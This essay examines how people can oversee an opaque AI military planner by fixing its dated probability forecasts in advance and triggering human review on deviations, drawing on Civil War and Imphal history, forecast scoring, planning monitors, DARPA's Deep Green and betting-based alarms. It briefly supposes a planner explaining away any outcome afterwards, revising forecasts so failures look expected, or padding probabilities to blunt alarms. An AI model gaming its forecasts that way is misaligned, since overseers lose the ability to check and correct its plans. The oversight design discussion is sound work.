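# Judging an AI's military plan in progress by the forecasts it made in advance

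## Why a sound plan can look like a failing one

Military planning by artificial intelligence (AI) covers any use of computer systems to recommend what an armed force should do, from the choice of a target to the course of a whole campaign. Recommending targets is an old use. The Aegis air-defence system on US Navy warships recommends which targets to shoot down and with which weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*, an account of a conference at the US Army War College. Attendees worried about campaign planning, where a system produces an opaque plan, meaning one whose reasoning the people carrying it out cannot follow or check. One expert told them that software could print a full proof that its plan was the best available, but that this would help nobody because no human could read through a search that large.

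A good military plan sometimes deliberately sacrifices a town or a rearguard, or accepts a week's delay. A commander who does not know why an AI's plan gives up a town cannot tell whether its loss is a step in the plan or the start of a defeat. One proposed solution is to have the AI state, before anyone moves, which losses and delays it expects and how likely each one is. People then re-examine the plan when events depart from those forecasts, not simply because the news is bad.

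### Vicksburg, and two plans that failed

In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill, who teaches at the Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, give an example from the American Civil War. By their account, the Union campaign against the Confederate city of Vicksburg, on the Mississippi River, had stalled in the spring of 1863. Ulysses S. Grant decided to march his army deep into enemy country, abandon his supply lines and attack the city from the rear. William Tecumseh Sherman, one of his senior generals, predicted defeat.

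Grant recounts the conversation in *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant*. Sherman told him that he was walking into a position that an enemy would gladly manoeuvre for a year to get him into, with a large river behind him and fortified enemy points above and below. Sherman argued that an army should move from a guarded base of supplies, and he wanted to go back to Memphis and begin again along the railway. Grant refused because he thought a retreat to Memphis would discourage the North so badly that neither recruits nor supplies would follow. Sherman put his objections in a letter, got no answer, and worked as hard for the plan as if it had been his own.

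Grant's plan succeeded. His troops began crossing the river on 30 April. Within twenty days, a force of fewer than 43,000 men had won five battles, taken the state capital and surrounded Vicksburg, losing about 4,400 killed, wounded and missing. The city surrendered on 4 July. Sherman had already given Grant all the credit for the move, which he had thought too risky, in a letter to his brother, *Major General William T. Sherman to Senator John Sherman, May 29, 1863*.

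Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to give commanders plans that seem as strange to them as Grant's did to Sherman, much as Go masters at first took move 37 by the program AlphaGo for a mistake. (They propose having several independently built AIs check one another.) The parallel with Sherman is loose, because he understood Grant's plan and thought it wrong, so the plan was not strictly opaque. He also formed his doubts before the march, and although most of the news was good once the army was across the river, it did little to resolve them. On 18 May, looking down from the hills outside the city after those five victories, Sherman told Grant that until that minute he had felt no positive assurance of success. The clearest setback came four days later, when a general assault reached the enemy's parapets but, as Grant admits, did not get inside them anywhere.

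Hill and Blair leave out the opposite case, in which a capable subordinate finds the plan senseless, obeys, and turns out to be right. On 3 July 1863, the day before Vicksburg surrendered, Robert E. Lee ordered an infantry assault on the Union centre at Gettysburg. James Longstreet, who had to direct it, recalled in *From Manassas to Appomattox* that he told Lee no fifteen thousand men ever assembled could take that position. Lee was tired of listening. Longstreet gave the order with a nod because he could not speak, and the attack failed. Longstreet had every reason to remember himself as far-sighted, and the publisher Macmillan notes beside an extract from the memoir that he wrote it more than thirty years after the battle. Even allowing for that, Sherman and Longstreet were both experienced and both objected on sound professional grounds, but only Lee's plan was bad.

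Imphal, in 1944, shows the middle of a campaign better than the assault at Gettysburg, which was over in an afternoon. That March, Lieutenant-General Renya Mutaguchi led a Japanese army of 85,000 from Burma into north-east India. According to the National Army Museum's *Battles of Imphal and Kohima*, he was relying on destroying the British corps at Imphal quickly and seizing its stores before his own supply line broke down. One of his divisional commanders considered him a "blockhead", but the offensive started well. By 29 March his troops had cut the road between Imphal and the hill town of Kohima. In early April they surrounded both places, and by the middle of the month they held all of Kohima except its central ridge.

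Mutaguchi's men never got the stores, and they starved in the monsoon while Allied aircraft flew nearly 19,000 tons of supplies and over 12,000 men in to the defenders. In the museum's judgement, he could have withdrawn fairly easily, but he persisted long after the offensive had plainly failed and lost 53,000 dead and missing. The Japan Center for Asian Historical Records puts the dead at more than 30,000 killed in the British counter-offensive and over 20,000 from illness and starvation. A Japanese magazine in its collection, dated 31 May 1944, still praised the army's brilliant achievements about two weeks after the division at Kohima had begun to pull back.

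An observer outside Vicksburg on 19 May 1863, or outside Imphal in early April 1944, would have seen an army that had just surrounded a garrison deep in hostile country. The army had no secure supply line and was living on what it could seize. The garrison had not surrendered, and enemy forces elsewhere might come to relieve it. In both campaigns the recent news was good, but the position looked reckless. The difference was supply. Grant's men opened roads to a river base within days, while the Vicksburg garrison had only the food it already held. At Imphal the garrison had enough to eat and the besieging army ran short.

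An observer who knew to watch the stores might have told the two apart fairly early. Knowing what to watch requires understanding which gains the plan needs, by what date, and which losses do not matter. Without that understanding, the observer has only readings that are about as likely in a campaign that will succeed as in one that will fail. Sherman could at least ask Grant. Someone carrying out an opaque plan can also ask, but cannot check the answer.

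### The parts of the scheme

The rest of this section uses an invented example. An AI planner has twenty days to get a force across a river and establish it on the far bank. Its plan leaves a weak garrison in a town upstream, where the enemy is likely to attack, and sends the main force across downstream. The people carrying out the plan do not know the town's purpose in it.

Before the operation starts, the planner states its committed forecast, a dated list of probabilities for later events in its own plan. Suppose the list includes a 60% chance that the plan reaches its goal, a 96% chance that the town falls by the end of day five, and a 3% chance that losses by then exceed 400. Saying that the planner "expects" the town to fall means only that the system output 96% for that event.

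A custodian outside the planner's reach, and preferably outside the headquarters running the operation, should keep the list of expected losses so that nobody can revise an entry after the event. The custodian must also keep the list secret, because an enemy who obtained it could learn which losses are bait. Such leaks are an ordinary risk. Before the French general Robert Nivelle attacked on the Chemin des Dames in April 1917, the Germans found a copy of his plan in a captured trench and strengthened their positions, according to *Robert, Georges Nivelle*, a page on the French government history site Chemins de mémoire.

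During the operation, people record indicators, which are things they can observe without understanding the plan, such as losses, ground held and days behind schedule. A setback is an indicator reading that would look bad to someone who knew nothing of the plan. The readings have to come from people or instruments that the planner does not control.

The review trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, for when people must stop and re-examine the plan. A simple version calls for a review whenever something happens that the forecast gave a 5% chance or less. Under that rule, the fall of the town on day four would not trigger a review, and neither would 300 casualties, but 450 would. A review would also be triggered if the town were still holding out at the end of day five, because the forecast gave that only a 4% chance, although anyone in the headquarters who did not know the forecast would probably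 be pleased. Such a mismatch between events and forecast is called a deviation, and it triggers a review whether events go better or worse than forecast.

The trigger requires a review but does not determine its outcome. After the review, the commander may continue the plan, pause it while people find out more, or replace it with another, which may be a withdrawal.

This scheme is largely a proposal, and no single field has developed all of it. Its parts come from methods for checking weather forecasts, the statistics of sequential prediction, research on game-playing programs and language models, and studies of how commanders handle bad news. Most of the evidence therefore concerns individual parts of the scheme, in settings fairly different from a battlefield.

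### Bad news and the chance of winning

The scheme depends on keeping the indicators apart from the win probability, the planner's current estimate of the chance that the plan reaches its goal. Indicators can get worse for days while the win probability stays level or climbs. Bayes' rule shows how, and its simplest form uses odds. A 60% chance is odds of 3 to 2. To take account of a new observation, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the plan is going to succeed than if it is going to fail:

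new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the planner puts the chance that the town falls by day five at 98% if the plan is going to succeed and 93% if it is going to fail. (Weighted by the 60% chance of success and 40% chance of failure, these give the 96% in the forecast.) If the town does fall by then, the likelihood ratio is 98/93, or about 1.05, and the win probability rises from 60% to 61%. The headquarters has lost a town and its garrison, but the outlook has hardly changed because the loss was almost certain whether the plan was going to succeed or fail.

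If the town holds, the ratio is 2% to 7%, or 2/7. Odds of 3 to 2 become 3 to 7, and the win probability drops to 30%. The enemy probably did not take the bait and still has its reserves near the real crossing. The planner's evaluation trajectory is the sequence of win probabilities it reports, which here is either 60% then 61% or 60% then 30%.

### What makes a forecast good

All of this assumes that the numbers can be trusted to some extent, which forecasters have standard ways of checking. A probability forecast has to include an event, a date and a number, such as "96% that the town falls by the end of day five". Nivelle hoped for a lightning-quick assault; he launched it on 16 April and suspended it on 21 April. A reviewer can check very little about a hope like that, because it doesn't include a time limit or a probability.

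Take ten plans, of which six succeed, and three planners that each gave every plan a win probability beforehand.

| Planner | Forecasts | Results | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% for all ten | 6 of 10 succeed | 0.24 |
| Discerning | 80% for five plans, 40% for the other five | 4 of 5 succeed, 2 of 5 succeed | 0.20 |
| Overconfident | 100% for the first five, 0% for the other five | 4 of 5 succeed, 2 of 5 succeed | 0.30 |

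A planner is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the plans work. The cautious planner is calibrated because it gave every plan a 60% chance and 60% of them worked. The discerning planner is also calibrated, at both of the probabilities it used. The overconfident planner is not, because a fifth of the plans it called certain successes failed, and two of those it said would fail succeeded.

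Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. The cautious planner has none, so its forecasts can't help anyone choose among the ten plans, whether or not they are calibrated. The discerning planner gave the eventual successes 67% on average and the eventual failures 50%. The overconfident planner sorted the plans into the same two groups as the discerning planner, so it ranks them equally well, but the size of its probabilities is wrong.

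Sharpness is how far forecasts are from the average. It depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before anyone knows the results. The overconfident planner is the sharpest of the three, but sharpness is valuable only in a forecaster that is also calibrated.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines these qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the plan succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The discerning planner's ten squares add up to 2.0, so its score is 0.20. The overconfident planner scores 0 on each of the seven plans it got right and 1 on each of the three it got wrong. Its average is 0.30, which is worse than that of the planner that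 said 60% every time.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating what it believes. A planner that believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If it says 90% to sound more convincing, it can expect a worse score of 0.25.

The same arithmetic works for smaller events within a plan, such as the fall of the town. Either way, it requires far more than ten cases. A planner whose 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will see exactly four successes in five forecasts only about 41% of the time.

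## The case for reviewing a plan when events depart from its forecast

A headquarters that stops to review its plan whenever a town is lost can review good plans slightly more often than bad ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 plans like the river crossing will succeed, and the town falls in 98% of the successes and 93% of the failures. The headquarters would then hold 960 reviews, 588 of good plans and 372 of bad ones. About 39% of the reviewed plans are failing, compared with 40% of all the plans, so the reviews find failing plans no more often than reviewing plans at random would.

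Now suppose people stop to review a plan only if the town is still holding at the end of day five. They hold 40 reviews, 12 of good plans and 28 (70%) of bad ones. That is a much better use of a staff's time, provided the planner's numbers are roughly right. But this single entry misses 372 of the 400 bad plans, so the forecast needs entries on several parts of the plan, such as the enemy's reserves, the bridges and the fuel.

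Bad news is evidence against a plan only if it is more likely when the plan is failing than when it is working. People carrying out a plan whose reasoning they can't follow have to depend on the planner for that judgement.

The planner has to give its forecast in advance because almost any event can be explained afterwards. If a town falls, the planner can output that the town was bait, and if it holds, that the garrison is tying down the enemy. Both explanations sound sensible, and people who cannot follow the plan have no grounds for rejecting either. But if the town's fall raises the probability of winning, its survival has to lower it. A planner that states its probabilities beforehand has to commit to which outcome is better for the plan before anyone knows which will happen.

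Reviewing a plan when events depart from its forecast might also have helped with a plan that people understood. At Imphal, a forecast recorded in advance would have had to include a date for Mutaguchi's capture of the British stores. That date could well have passed in April 1944, when commanders looking at the map still saw no reason to stop.

### Surprising good news

Unexpected success can be a reason to halt an operation, perverse as that seems, because the planner works out all its forecasts from one model of the enemy, the ground and its own side's forces. When something happens that was very unlikely under the model, it may be luck, or the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong, every later step of the plan rests on the same mistake, even if the first sign of it was welcome.

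Suppose the main force crosses the river with 20 casualties when the forecast gave a 95% chance of more than 100. The enemy may be weaker than the planner assumed, so the plan is too cautious and a faster advance may be possible. Or the enemy may have pulled its reserves back to where they can hit the bridgehead four days later. The two situations would look the same on the day of the crossing. A review gives people a reason to send out patrols and find out which it is.

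The research that comes closest to testing this argument is on execution monitoring, a branch of AI planning in which programs compare events with what a plan requires or predicts. In *Computing Numeric Expectations for Cognitive Agents*, Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila tried several kinds of check in two simulated worlds. In one of them, a program had to collect all the blocks of one colour and store them in a depot with a weight limit. After each action there was a 2% chance that another actor would drop an extra block into the depot. The extra block used up capacity that the program needed for its own blocks, even though it seemed helpful. Programs that did not track the total weight failed in roughly 70% of 200 trials, mostly because they overloaded the depot.

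One program compared the weight with its forecast and also checked what its remaining steps needed. Another kept no forecast of the weight and only checked that the goal could still be reached. Neither program ever failed. The experiment therefore shows that a surplus can make a plan fail, but not that detecting the surplus requires a forecast.

Forecasts have a clearer advantage in the other world. A rover had to drive around a ten-by-ten grid and light three beacons, and after each action there was a 5% chance of damage that made it burn more fuel until repaired. In Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila's worked example, the rover should have between 6.7 and 7.3 units of fuel left after its third move, and needs only about 1.1 to finish. A reading of 5 would be more than enough to finish, but it would suggest that something had broken. Programs that checked only whether the rover could still finish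 did not detect the damage until the fuel had run too low to complete the plan, while the others detected it after one action. The programs that detected it late used the most fuel over 200 trials.

Forecasts were not enough, though. One program compared events only with the expected effects of the actions it had already taken. It failed in 27% of the rover trials because it tried to light beacons after losing the fuel for them, and in 29% of the block trials because it reached for blocks that the other actor had removed. A headquarters at the river would make the same mistake if it found every loss in line with the forecast but never checked that it still had its bridging equipment. The review trigger should therefore be used with a check that the next steps are still possible.

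### Which departures matter

Most departures from a forecast are harmless, which is a problem for any rule that stops a plan because of them. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, measured how often a disturbance changes what a program should do. Their planner searches possible sequences of actions for the best way to reach a goal. It keeps the alternatives it considered but did not choose, and works out which facts determine the value of each one. During execution, a monitor checks which facts have changed, recalculates only the values that depend on them, and triggers replanning if an alternative has become better or the old plan has become impossible.

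Their example is a buyer who can go to either of two markets. Say the first market costs 10 in travel and 5 per item, and the second costs 20 in travel and 4 per item. For eight items, the first is the better choice, at 50 against 52. The monitor ignores a price change at a third market that the buyer never considered, because it has no effect on the plan. If the order grows to twelve items, the first market costs 70 and the second 68, so the plan should change. A rule that triggered a review only after bad news would miss this change, because nothing has gone wrong for the buyer in the ordinary sense.

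Fritz and McIlraith ran 2,574 tests on shopping problems of this kind, each time changing one fact after the planner had finished. In 1,785 cases the monitor confirmed that the plan was still the best one. In 105 the plan no longer worked. In the other 684 the monitor called for a new plan, but in 340 of those the planner came back with the old one. A rule that replanned after every discrepancy would therefore have done so needlessly about 83% of the time. (The monitor was also around 200 times faster than replanning, on average, which matters more to a robot than to a headquarters.)

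If military plans are anything like this, a list of everything the planner can predict would produce many pointless reviews. The list should concentrate on the facts the plan depends on. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives a way to choose among them, by valuing a report according to the odds that it could change the plan and how good the best plan would be without it. By that standard, an indicator is worth little if the commander would carry on regardless of the reading, or if there is no better plan to switch to.

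This is in tension with the argument about surprising good news. The shopping monitor assumes that its model of how actions work is correct and that only the state of the world has changed. Under that assumption, it is right to ignore the third market. In a war the model itself is in doubt, and an event in an unimportant place can be evidence about it. If enemy guns outrange the planner's estimate in a sector that the plan does not need, they will probably outrange it at the river too. A good trigger for review would therefore include both the failure of something the plan relies on and any event so improbable that it casts doubt on the model. Fritz and McIlraith's *Monitoring Policy Execution* (2007) addresses both planning with an incorrect model and the occurrence of unlikely outcomes that the planner had discarded to save time.

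Their approach has one advantage for opaque plans, which is that a program can check the stored alternatives without anyone having to understand them. But the planner must have kept those alternatives, and a system that outputs a finished plan without an explicit search may not do so. The check is also only as reliable as the model that produced the alternatives.

### Planning to notice

A forecast is useless unless someone observes what it predicts. Atkins and Durfee (1997), in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, start from the premise that a system with limited sensors and computing power will not notice unexpected events unless it is explicitly tasked with looking for them. They worked on CIRCA, a control system that plans an aircraft's actions and schedules each one in time to prevent a crash. CIRCA lacks the resources to prepare for everything, so they had it add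 tests for three kinds of situation that its plan did not cover.

- A dead end is a situation in which the aircraft is safe but can no longer reach its goal.
- A removed state is one that the planner knew about but left out because it was unlikely and there was no time to prepare for it.
- An imminent-failure state is one that the planner thought could not arise, and that leads straight to disaster.

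Atkins and Durfee tried this in a flight simulator by making the landing gear retract just before landing. Without the tests, the aircraft crashed in both runs. In one it landed on its belly, and in the other it reached a dead end, avoiding the ground but flying straight on until it ran out of fuel. With the tests, the aircraft flew around for another attempt in all five runs and landed safely in four. In the fifth, the system had no means of lowering the gear, and the aircraft circled until it ran out of fuel.

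The researchers chose the faults in the seven runs themselves, so the runs are more a demonstration than a measurement. They do show a weakness of triggers that respond only to disasters. An aircraft in a dead end can fly on without incident until its fuel runs out, just as a siege can fail without a single disastrous day. Forecasts with dates reveal these failures because the landing or the surrender doesn't happen on time. CIRCA cannot test for a situation involving something that its model leaves out altogether. Committed forecasts have the same limit, since a planner with no concept of a flooded road cannot give a probability for one.

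Trouble also has to be noticed while there is still time to respond. The simulated aircraft was high enough, and far enough from the runway, for CIRCA to finish a new plan before the aircraft hit the ground. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, deals with this problem by preparing the response in advance. It proposes that an AI system should come with a mathematical model of the world, a statement of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system will stay within them if the model is right. Because the model may be wrong, a runtime monitor compares it with observations and switches the system to a safe fallback policy when they contradict it.

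This is the most automatic form of the deviation trigger, but it still tests whether the model fits, and bad news alone does not show that it doesn't. A safe fallback is harder to find in war. An aircraft can usually go around again, but a force halfway across a river may be in more danger if it stops than if it keeps going. That is a good reason for the military version of the trigger to call only for a review.

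### Deep Green

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried to build something close to this for ground combat. In 2007 it invited proposals for a program called Deep Green, run by an Army officer, John Surdu. Surdu said in AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* that he had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned plans before anyone could carry them out. He wanted commanders to prepare options during an operation, before they needed them.

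The design had three main parts. The first, Commander's Associate, would take a plan that a commander sketched on a screen and talked through, and turn it into something a computer could use. The second, Blitzkrieg, would take the options for all sides and generate many different futures from them. Surdu complained that most existing combat models favoured the middle of the range of results. If two forces met, Blitzkrieg was supposed to produce a future in which one side collapsed quickly, another in which the losing side broke off and the winner had to decide whether to pursue, and another in which both withdrew after heavy losses. It would estimate the relative likelihood of each and continue simulating from there.

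Only the third part, Crystal Ball, resembled a review trigger. According to the DARPA solicitation quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, it would use reports from the Army's command systems to update the likelihood of each future during the operation. It would drop futures that had become very improbable and prompt the commander to prepare options for those becoming likelier. Surdu told AFCEA that it would also alert commanders when a bad outcome began to eclipse a particularly good one.

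Deep Green differed from the scheme in two ways. First, its plans came mostly from people. According to the solicitation, leaders in the field generally did not want machine-made courses of action, and only modest funding was offered for them, so a commander using Deep Green would normally have known why the plan gave up a town. Second, its forecasts were always changing. In Arena War, a test game described in USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess*, a player entered a plan and some expectations about the opponent, and the software drew up a new graph of possible futures at fixed intervals. A fresh forecast is better for choosing the next move, but unless someone keeps the old ones, no one can compare them with what happened, and a planner that has been wrong every day for a week can still have a reasonable forecast for tomorrow.

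Dropping improbable futures is also risky, for the same reason that CIRCA needed tests for the states it removed. If the battle follows a branch that the software has deleted, all the remaining branches are wrong, and comparing their likelihoods will not reveal the error. Checking events against a committed forecast would reveal it, because the event that started the branch was listed with a low probability.

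Surdu's measure of success for Deep Green was whether it gave a commander and staff enough warning to do better with it than without it. He also set a target of analysing three options for each side in under 30 minutes in the first phase, and in three minutes by the end of the third. DARPA planned to test the system twice in each phase and hired a separate contractor to run the tests.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) lists an initial prototype of Deep Green among the achievements of fiscal 2010, along with evaluation exercises in which military operators used it in simulations, but gives no results for warning time, speed or anything else. In DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), the agency planned to test Deep Green against a live, intelligent enemy and finish moving it into the Army's command systems in fiscal 2011. A year later, it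 had postponed both to fiscal 2012. Spending was to fall from $15.8 million in fiscal 2010 to $4.2 million in fiscal 2012, when the Army would take over the technology.

Those figures are consistent with a planned end to the research programme, but they don't show whether the Army ever used what it was due to receive. Deep Green shows that a serious military buyer wanted software to "identify when a plan is going awry" and that contractors could build a prototype, but not that the alerts were correct or early enough to be useful.

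### Current systems

It is unclear whether any military planning system tested or fielded in 2025 or 2026 records committed forecasts, meaning forecasts that are fixed before the operation begins and checked against reports from the field. The obvious candidates are Thunderforge, a planning project that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit started with the company Scale AI in 2025, and the US Air Force's DASH experiments, in which software suggests courses of action to battle managers. A system that only produces options quickly, or predicts how each would turn out, would not qualify. For software that already predicts outcomes, most of the extra work would be saving a copy of the predictions and finding someone outside the headquarters to hold it.

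## How a departure from the forecast is measured

The river example called for a review whenever something happened that the forecast had given a 5% chance or less. This rule raises too many false alarms when a forecast has many entries. If twenty independent entries each have a 5% chance of triggering a review, even a perfectly accurate forecast will trigger at least one 64% of the time. The rule also judges each event separately, so it can miss a run of mildly bad days that together should prompt a review. A better measure adds up the evidence over the whole operation, and it must stay reliable even if staff check the total every morning.

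### A ten-day plan

Suppose a ten-day plan begins with hard fighting and then gets easier. The planner forecasts a 60% chance of a setback on each of the first five days and 20% on each of the last five. Call the plan sound if those numbers are right. The staff worry that the plan is unsound and the fighting will never ease, leaving the chance of a setback at 60% every day. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that one day's result does not affect the next.

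The likelihood ratio of each day's result determines how much that result counts. Instead of comparing success with failure, as in the river example, the ratio here is the probability of the result if the plan is unsound divided by its probability if the plan is sound. A ratio above 1 is therefore evidence against the plan.

| Result | Chance if sound | Chance if unsound | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
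| Setback, days 1–5 | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Quiet day, days 1–5 | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Setback, days 6–10 | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Quiet day, days 6–10 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |

Events in the first five days don't change the odds that the plan is unsound, even if there are five setbacks in a row. From day six, each setback triples those odds and each quiet day halves them.

If 10% of this planner's plans are unsound, the odds that this one is unsound start at 1 to 9. Setbacks on days six, seven and eight multiply those odds by 27, to 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance. If the last two days are then quiet, the chance falls to 43%.

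A staff without the forecast might decide to review a plan after three setbacks. That rule would stop 68% of sound plans and the same share of unsound ones by the end of day five, before anyone could have learned whether a plan was sound.

### An alarm that people can check every day

The staff can turn the ratios into an alarm by starting at 1, multiplying by each day's ratio, and holding a review if the running product reaches a level fixed in advance, such as 20. They don't need to know what share of plans are unsound to do this.

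Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, explains such products as winnings. Suppose an officer who doubts the forecast starts with one dollar of play money and bets each evening on the next day's result, at the odds the forecast implies. Before each late day she puts 60% of her money on a setback and 40% on a quiet day. The forecast gives a setback a 20% chance, so a bet on one pays back $5 per dollar, and a setback triples her money. A bet on a quiet day pays back $1.25 per dollar, so a quiet day halves her money. If the forecast is right, the bets are fair, because a 20% chance of tripling her money and an 80% chance of halving it average out to no gain or loss. If she turns one dollar into 27, either she was lucky or the forecast is wrong. Shafer suggests that multiplying the stake by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might settle the matter.

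Her running total is called a test martingale, which is the money of someone who starts with one unit, makes only fair bets and can never go into debt. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea to the 1939 thesis of Jean Ville, who proved that the chance of such a total ever reaching a level *c* is at most 1/*c*.

Suppose the officer stops betting as soon as she has $20. Her bets were all fair, so she still ends with $1 on average. If she reached $20 more than 5% of the time, that average would have to be above $1, because she can never have less than $0. An alarm at 20 therefore sounds for at most 5% of true forecasts, no matter how often the staff looks. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level offers that protection only for a single look at a time chosen beforehand.

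In the ten-day plan, the alarm set at 20 sounds if the first three of the five late days all bring setbacks, or if any four of the five do. The table compares this alarm with alarms set at lower levels and with the rule of counting to three setbacks.

| Rule | Sound plans reviewed by day 10 | Unsound plans reviewed by day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Three setbacks | 86% | 99% |
| Alarm at 5 | 8% | 71% |
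| Alarm at 10 | 3% | 48% |
| Alarm at 20 | 1.2% | 37% |

If one plan in ten is unsound, about 78% of the reviews at level 20 would be of unsound plans, compared with half at level 5 and only 11% under the rule of three setbacks. The level of 20 comes from statisticians' habit of tolerating 5% false alarms and has no military basis. A headquarters that can hold a review in an hour and might lose a division to an unsound plan should probably set the level much lower.

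The alarm at 20 misses most unsound plans because five informative days are too few. Shafer recommends working out in advance how much a bet could be expected to win if the doubter is right. An unsound plan will typically have three setbacks and two quiet days in its second half, which gives 27 × ¼, or 6.75. A staff that did this calculation before the operation would know it needed a lower level or more indicators.

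The false-alarm rate of 1.2% is also well below the guaranteed maximum of 5%, because the product jumps past 20 to 27 or 40.5 and the plan ends soon afterwards. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, a 2022 review, describes Ville's limit as "quite tight" in practice, but a ten-day plan is too short for that to hold.

Once the alarm has sounded, people still have to judge how strong the evidence is. Shafer and colleagues point out that the highest value reached so far overstates the evidence against a forecast. If three late setbacks are followed by two quiet days, the peak is 27 but the current product is 6.75. Reviewers should use the peak to decide whether to hold a review, and the current product to judge the evidence once it begins.

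*CURA* (2026) describes an alarm like this for computer-use agents, AI programs that operate a computer on a user's behalf. It bets against the hypothesis that the run in progress behaves like a successful run. With the limit on false alarms set at 10%, it sounded in 9.7% of successful runs. It gave earlier warning than an alarm with a threshold tuned on past successes, but it caught fewer failures. The researchers had 290 successful runs to learn what success looks like. Outside a simulator, a military planner will have far fewer, so its own forecast has to serve as the standard.

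### When the days are connected

The guarantee depends on the forecast being right about how one day affects the next. Suppose the 20% chance of a setback on each late day comes entirely from the risk of a storm that arrives on day six and stays until the end. Each day's entry is correct on its own, but one sound plan in five will have five setbacks in a row and set off the alarm at 20. That is four times the promised limit on false alarms. The planner therefore has to give probabilities that depend on earlier events, such as a 0% chance of a setback on day seven after a quiet day six and a 100% chance after a stormy one.

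*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) shows how badly alarms can fail on real streams of forecasts. The data did not meet the assumptions behind the alarms, and one family of alarms sounded in all 135 runs at every level tested. The paper recommends publishing how often an alarm sounds on clean data, when nothing is wrong. A headquarters could use exercises to measure and publish that rate. Most of the damage in the study came from the automatic response to the alarm, which is another reason for a military trigger to prompt a review and leave the decision to people.

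Shafer's method also allows the planner to issue a new forecast every evening. One of his examples is a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, whether to predict rain or temperature. The doubter bets against that day's forecast and carries her winnings over to the next day. This would have fixed a weakness in Deep Green, whose forecasts were always changing, because the winnings are a record of every earlier mistake. But a planner that can revise its forecast can also forecast a higher chance of setbacks as its plan fails, and then the setbacks are no longer surprising.

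### Choosing what to bet on

The rival forecast of 60% on every day was invented for the example. In a real operation, somebody has to choose the rival forecast by deciding what a failing plan would look like. A bad choice lowers the chance of catching an unsound plan. It does not raise the limit on false alarms, because the reason for making a bet does not affect whether it is fair, provided the bettor declares it before the result is known.

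Suppose that in a failing plan late setbacks happen on 30% of days. The forecast of 20% is wrong, but an officer who bets as if the chance were 60% will lose more on the quiet days than she gains on the setbacks, and her money will get closer to zero the longer the operation goes on. (These bets gain in the long run only if setbacks happen on more than about 39% of days.) A low total may therefore mean only that she should have bet differently, and Shafer warns against reading it as support for the forecast.

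If people know the probabilities under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is the obvious bet, and its winnings grow fastest on average when the rival hypothesis is true. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) notes that there is no obvious bet once either hypothesis is vague. Failure in war is a very vague hypothesis. The planner can supply one rival itself by giving each probability twice, once assuming the plan succeeds and once assuming it fails, as it did for the town in the river example. But a planner that has misjudged the enemy has probably also misjudged how its plan would fail, so some rivals should come from staff officers or from records of earlier failures.

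The officer can also bet on surprisingly good news by dividing her dollar among several rivals. Five quiet days at the start of the ten-day plan have only a 1% chance under the forecast, but they leave the original product at 1 because they have the same 1% chance under the original rival. To catch this, she can put 50 cents on the original rival and 50 cents on a second rival, in which the enemy has left and the chance of a setback is only 10% on each of the first five days. Each early quiet day multiplies the second 50 cents by 2.25. By day five it has grown to about $29, and the alarm, set at 20, sounds that day.

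This extra protection has only small drawbacks. With half the money on each rival, the alarm catches 34% of the original unsound plans, down from 37%, and sounds for 1.7% of sound ones, up from 1.2%.

A vague forecast weakens the alarm far more. Suppose the planner says only that the chance of a late setback is between 10% and 30%. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the limit on false alarms to hold for every process the stated range allows, so the officer has to accept odds based on 30%. A setback then only doubles her money and a quiet day cuts it to 57%, so the alarm at 20 sounds only if all five late days bring setbacks, which happens in 8% of unsound plans. A planner that expected 20% but padded its forecast to 30% would weaken the alarm by the same amount. If the planner gives an event no chance at all and it happens, the forecast is refuted at once.

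### Why a planner cannot forecast a dip in its own win probability

A coherent planner cannot forecast that its own evaluation will follow a path such as "80% at the start, 50% halfway, 95% near the end", though a commander might also like such a forecast so that nobody panics when the figure falls to 50%. If the planner already knew it would be at 50% halfway through, it would have every reason to be at 50% today.

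A coherent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it might report later, weighted by how likely each one is. This is called the martingale property. For example, a planner whose forecast is 80% can expect a one-in-four chance of falling to 50% and a three-in-four chance of rising to 90%, because ¼ × 50 + ¾ × 90 = 80.

The chance that the ten-day plan is unsound follows the same rule. It stays at 10% through the first five days, whatever happens. Across sound and unsound plans together, day six has a 24% chance of a setback, which would raise the figure to 25%, and a 76% chance of being quiet, which would lower it to about 5.3%. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 10%.

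A planner can therefore forecast falling indicators and how widely its win probability is likely to spread, but it cannot forecast that its win probability will fall on average. In the ten-day plan, for example, it can forecast three setbacks in the first five days and no change in its assessment. If a hundred plans start at 80% with the chances just given, about 25 will fall to 50%, and 12 or 13 of those will still succeed. A single fall to 50% is not a deviation, since the planner gave it a one-in-four chance, but it would be a deviation if half the plans fell that far.

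People can check for this by comparing the average win probability halfway through a set of plans with the average at the start. In this example, chance alone would shift the average across a hundred independent plans by more than about 3.5 points only one time in twenty.

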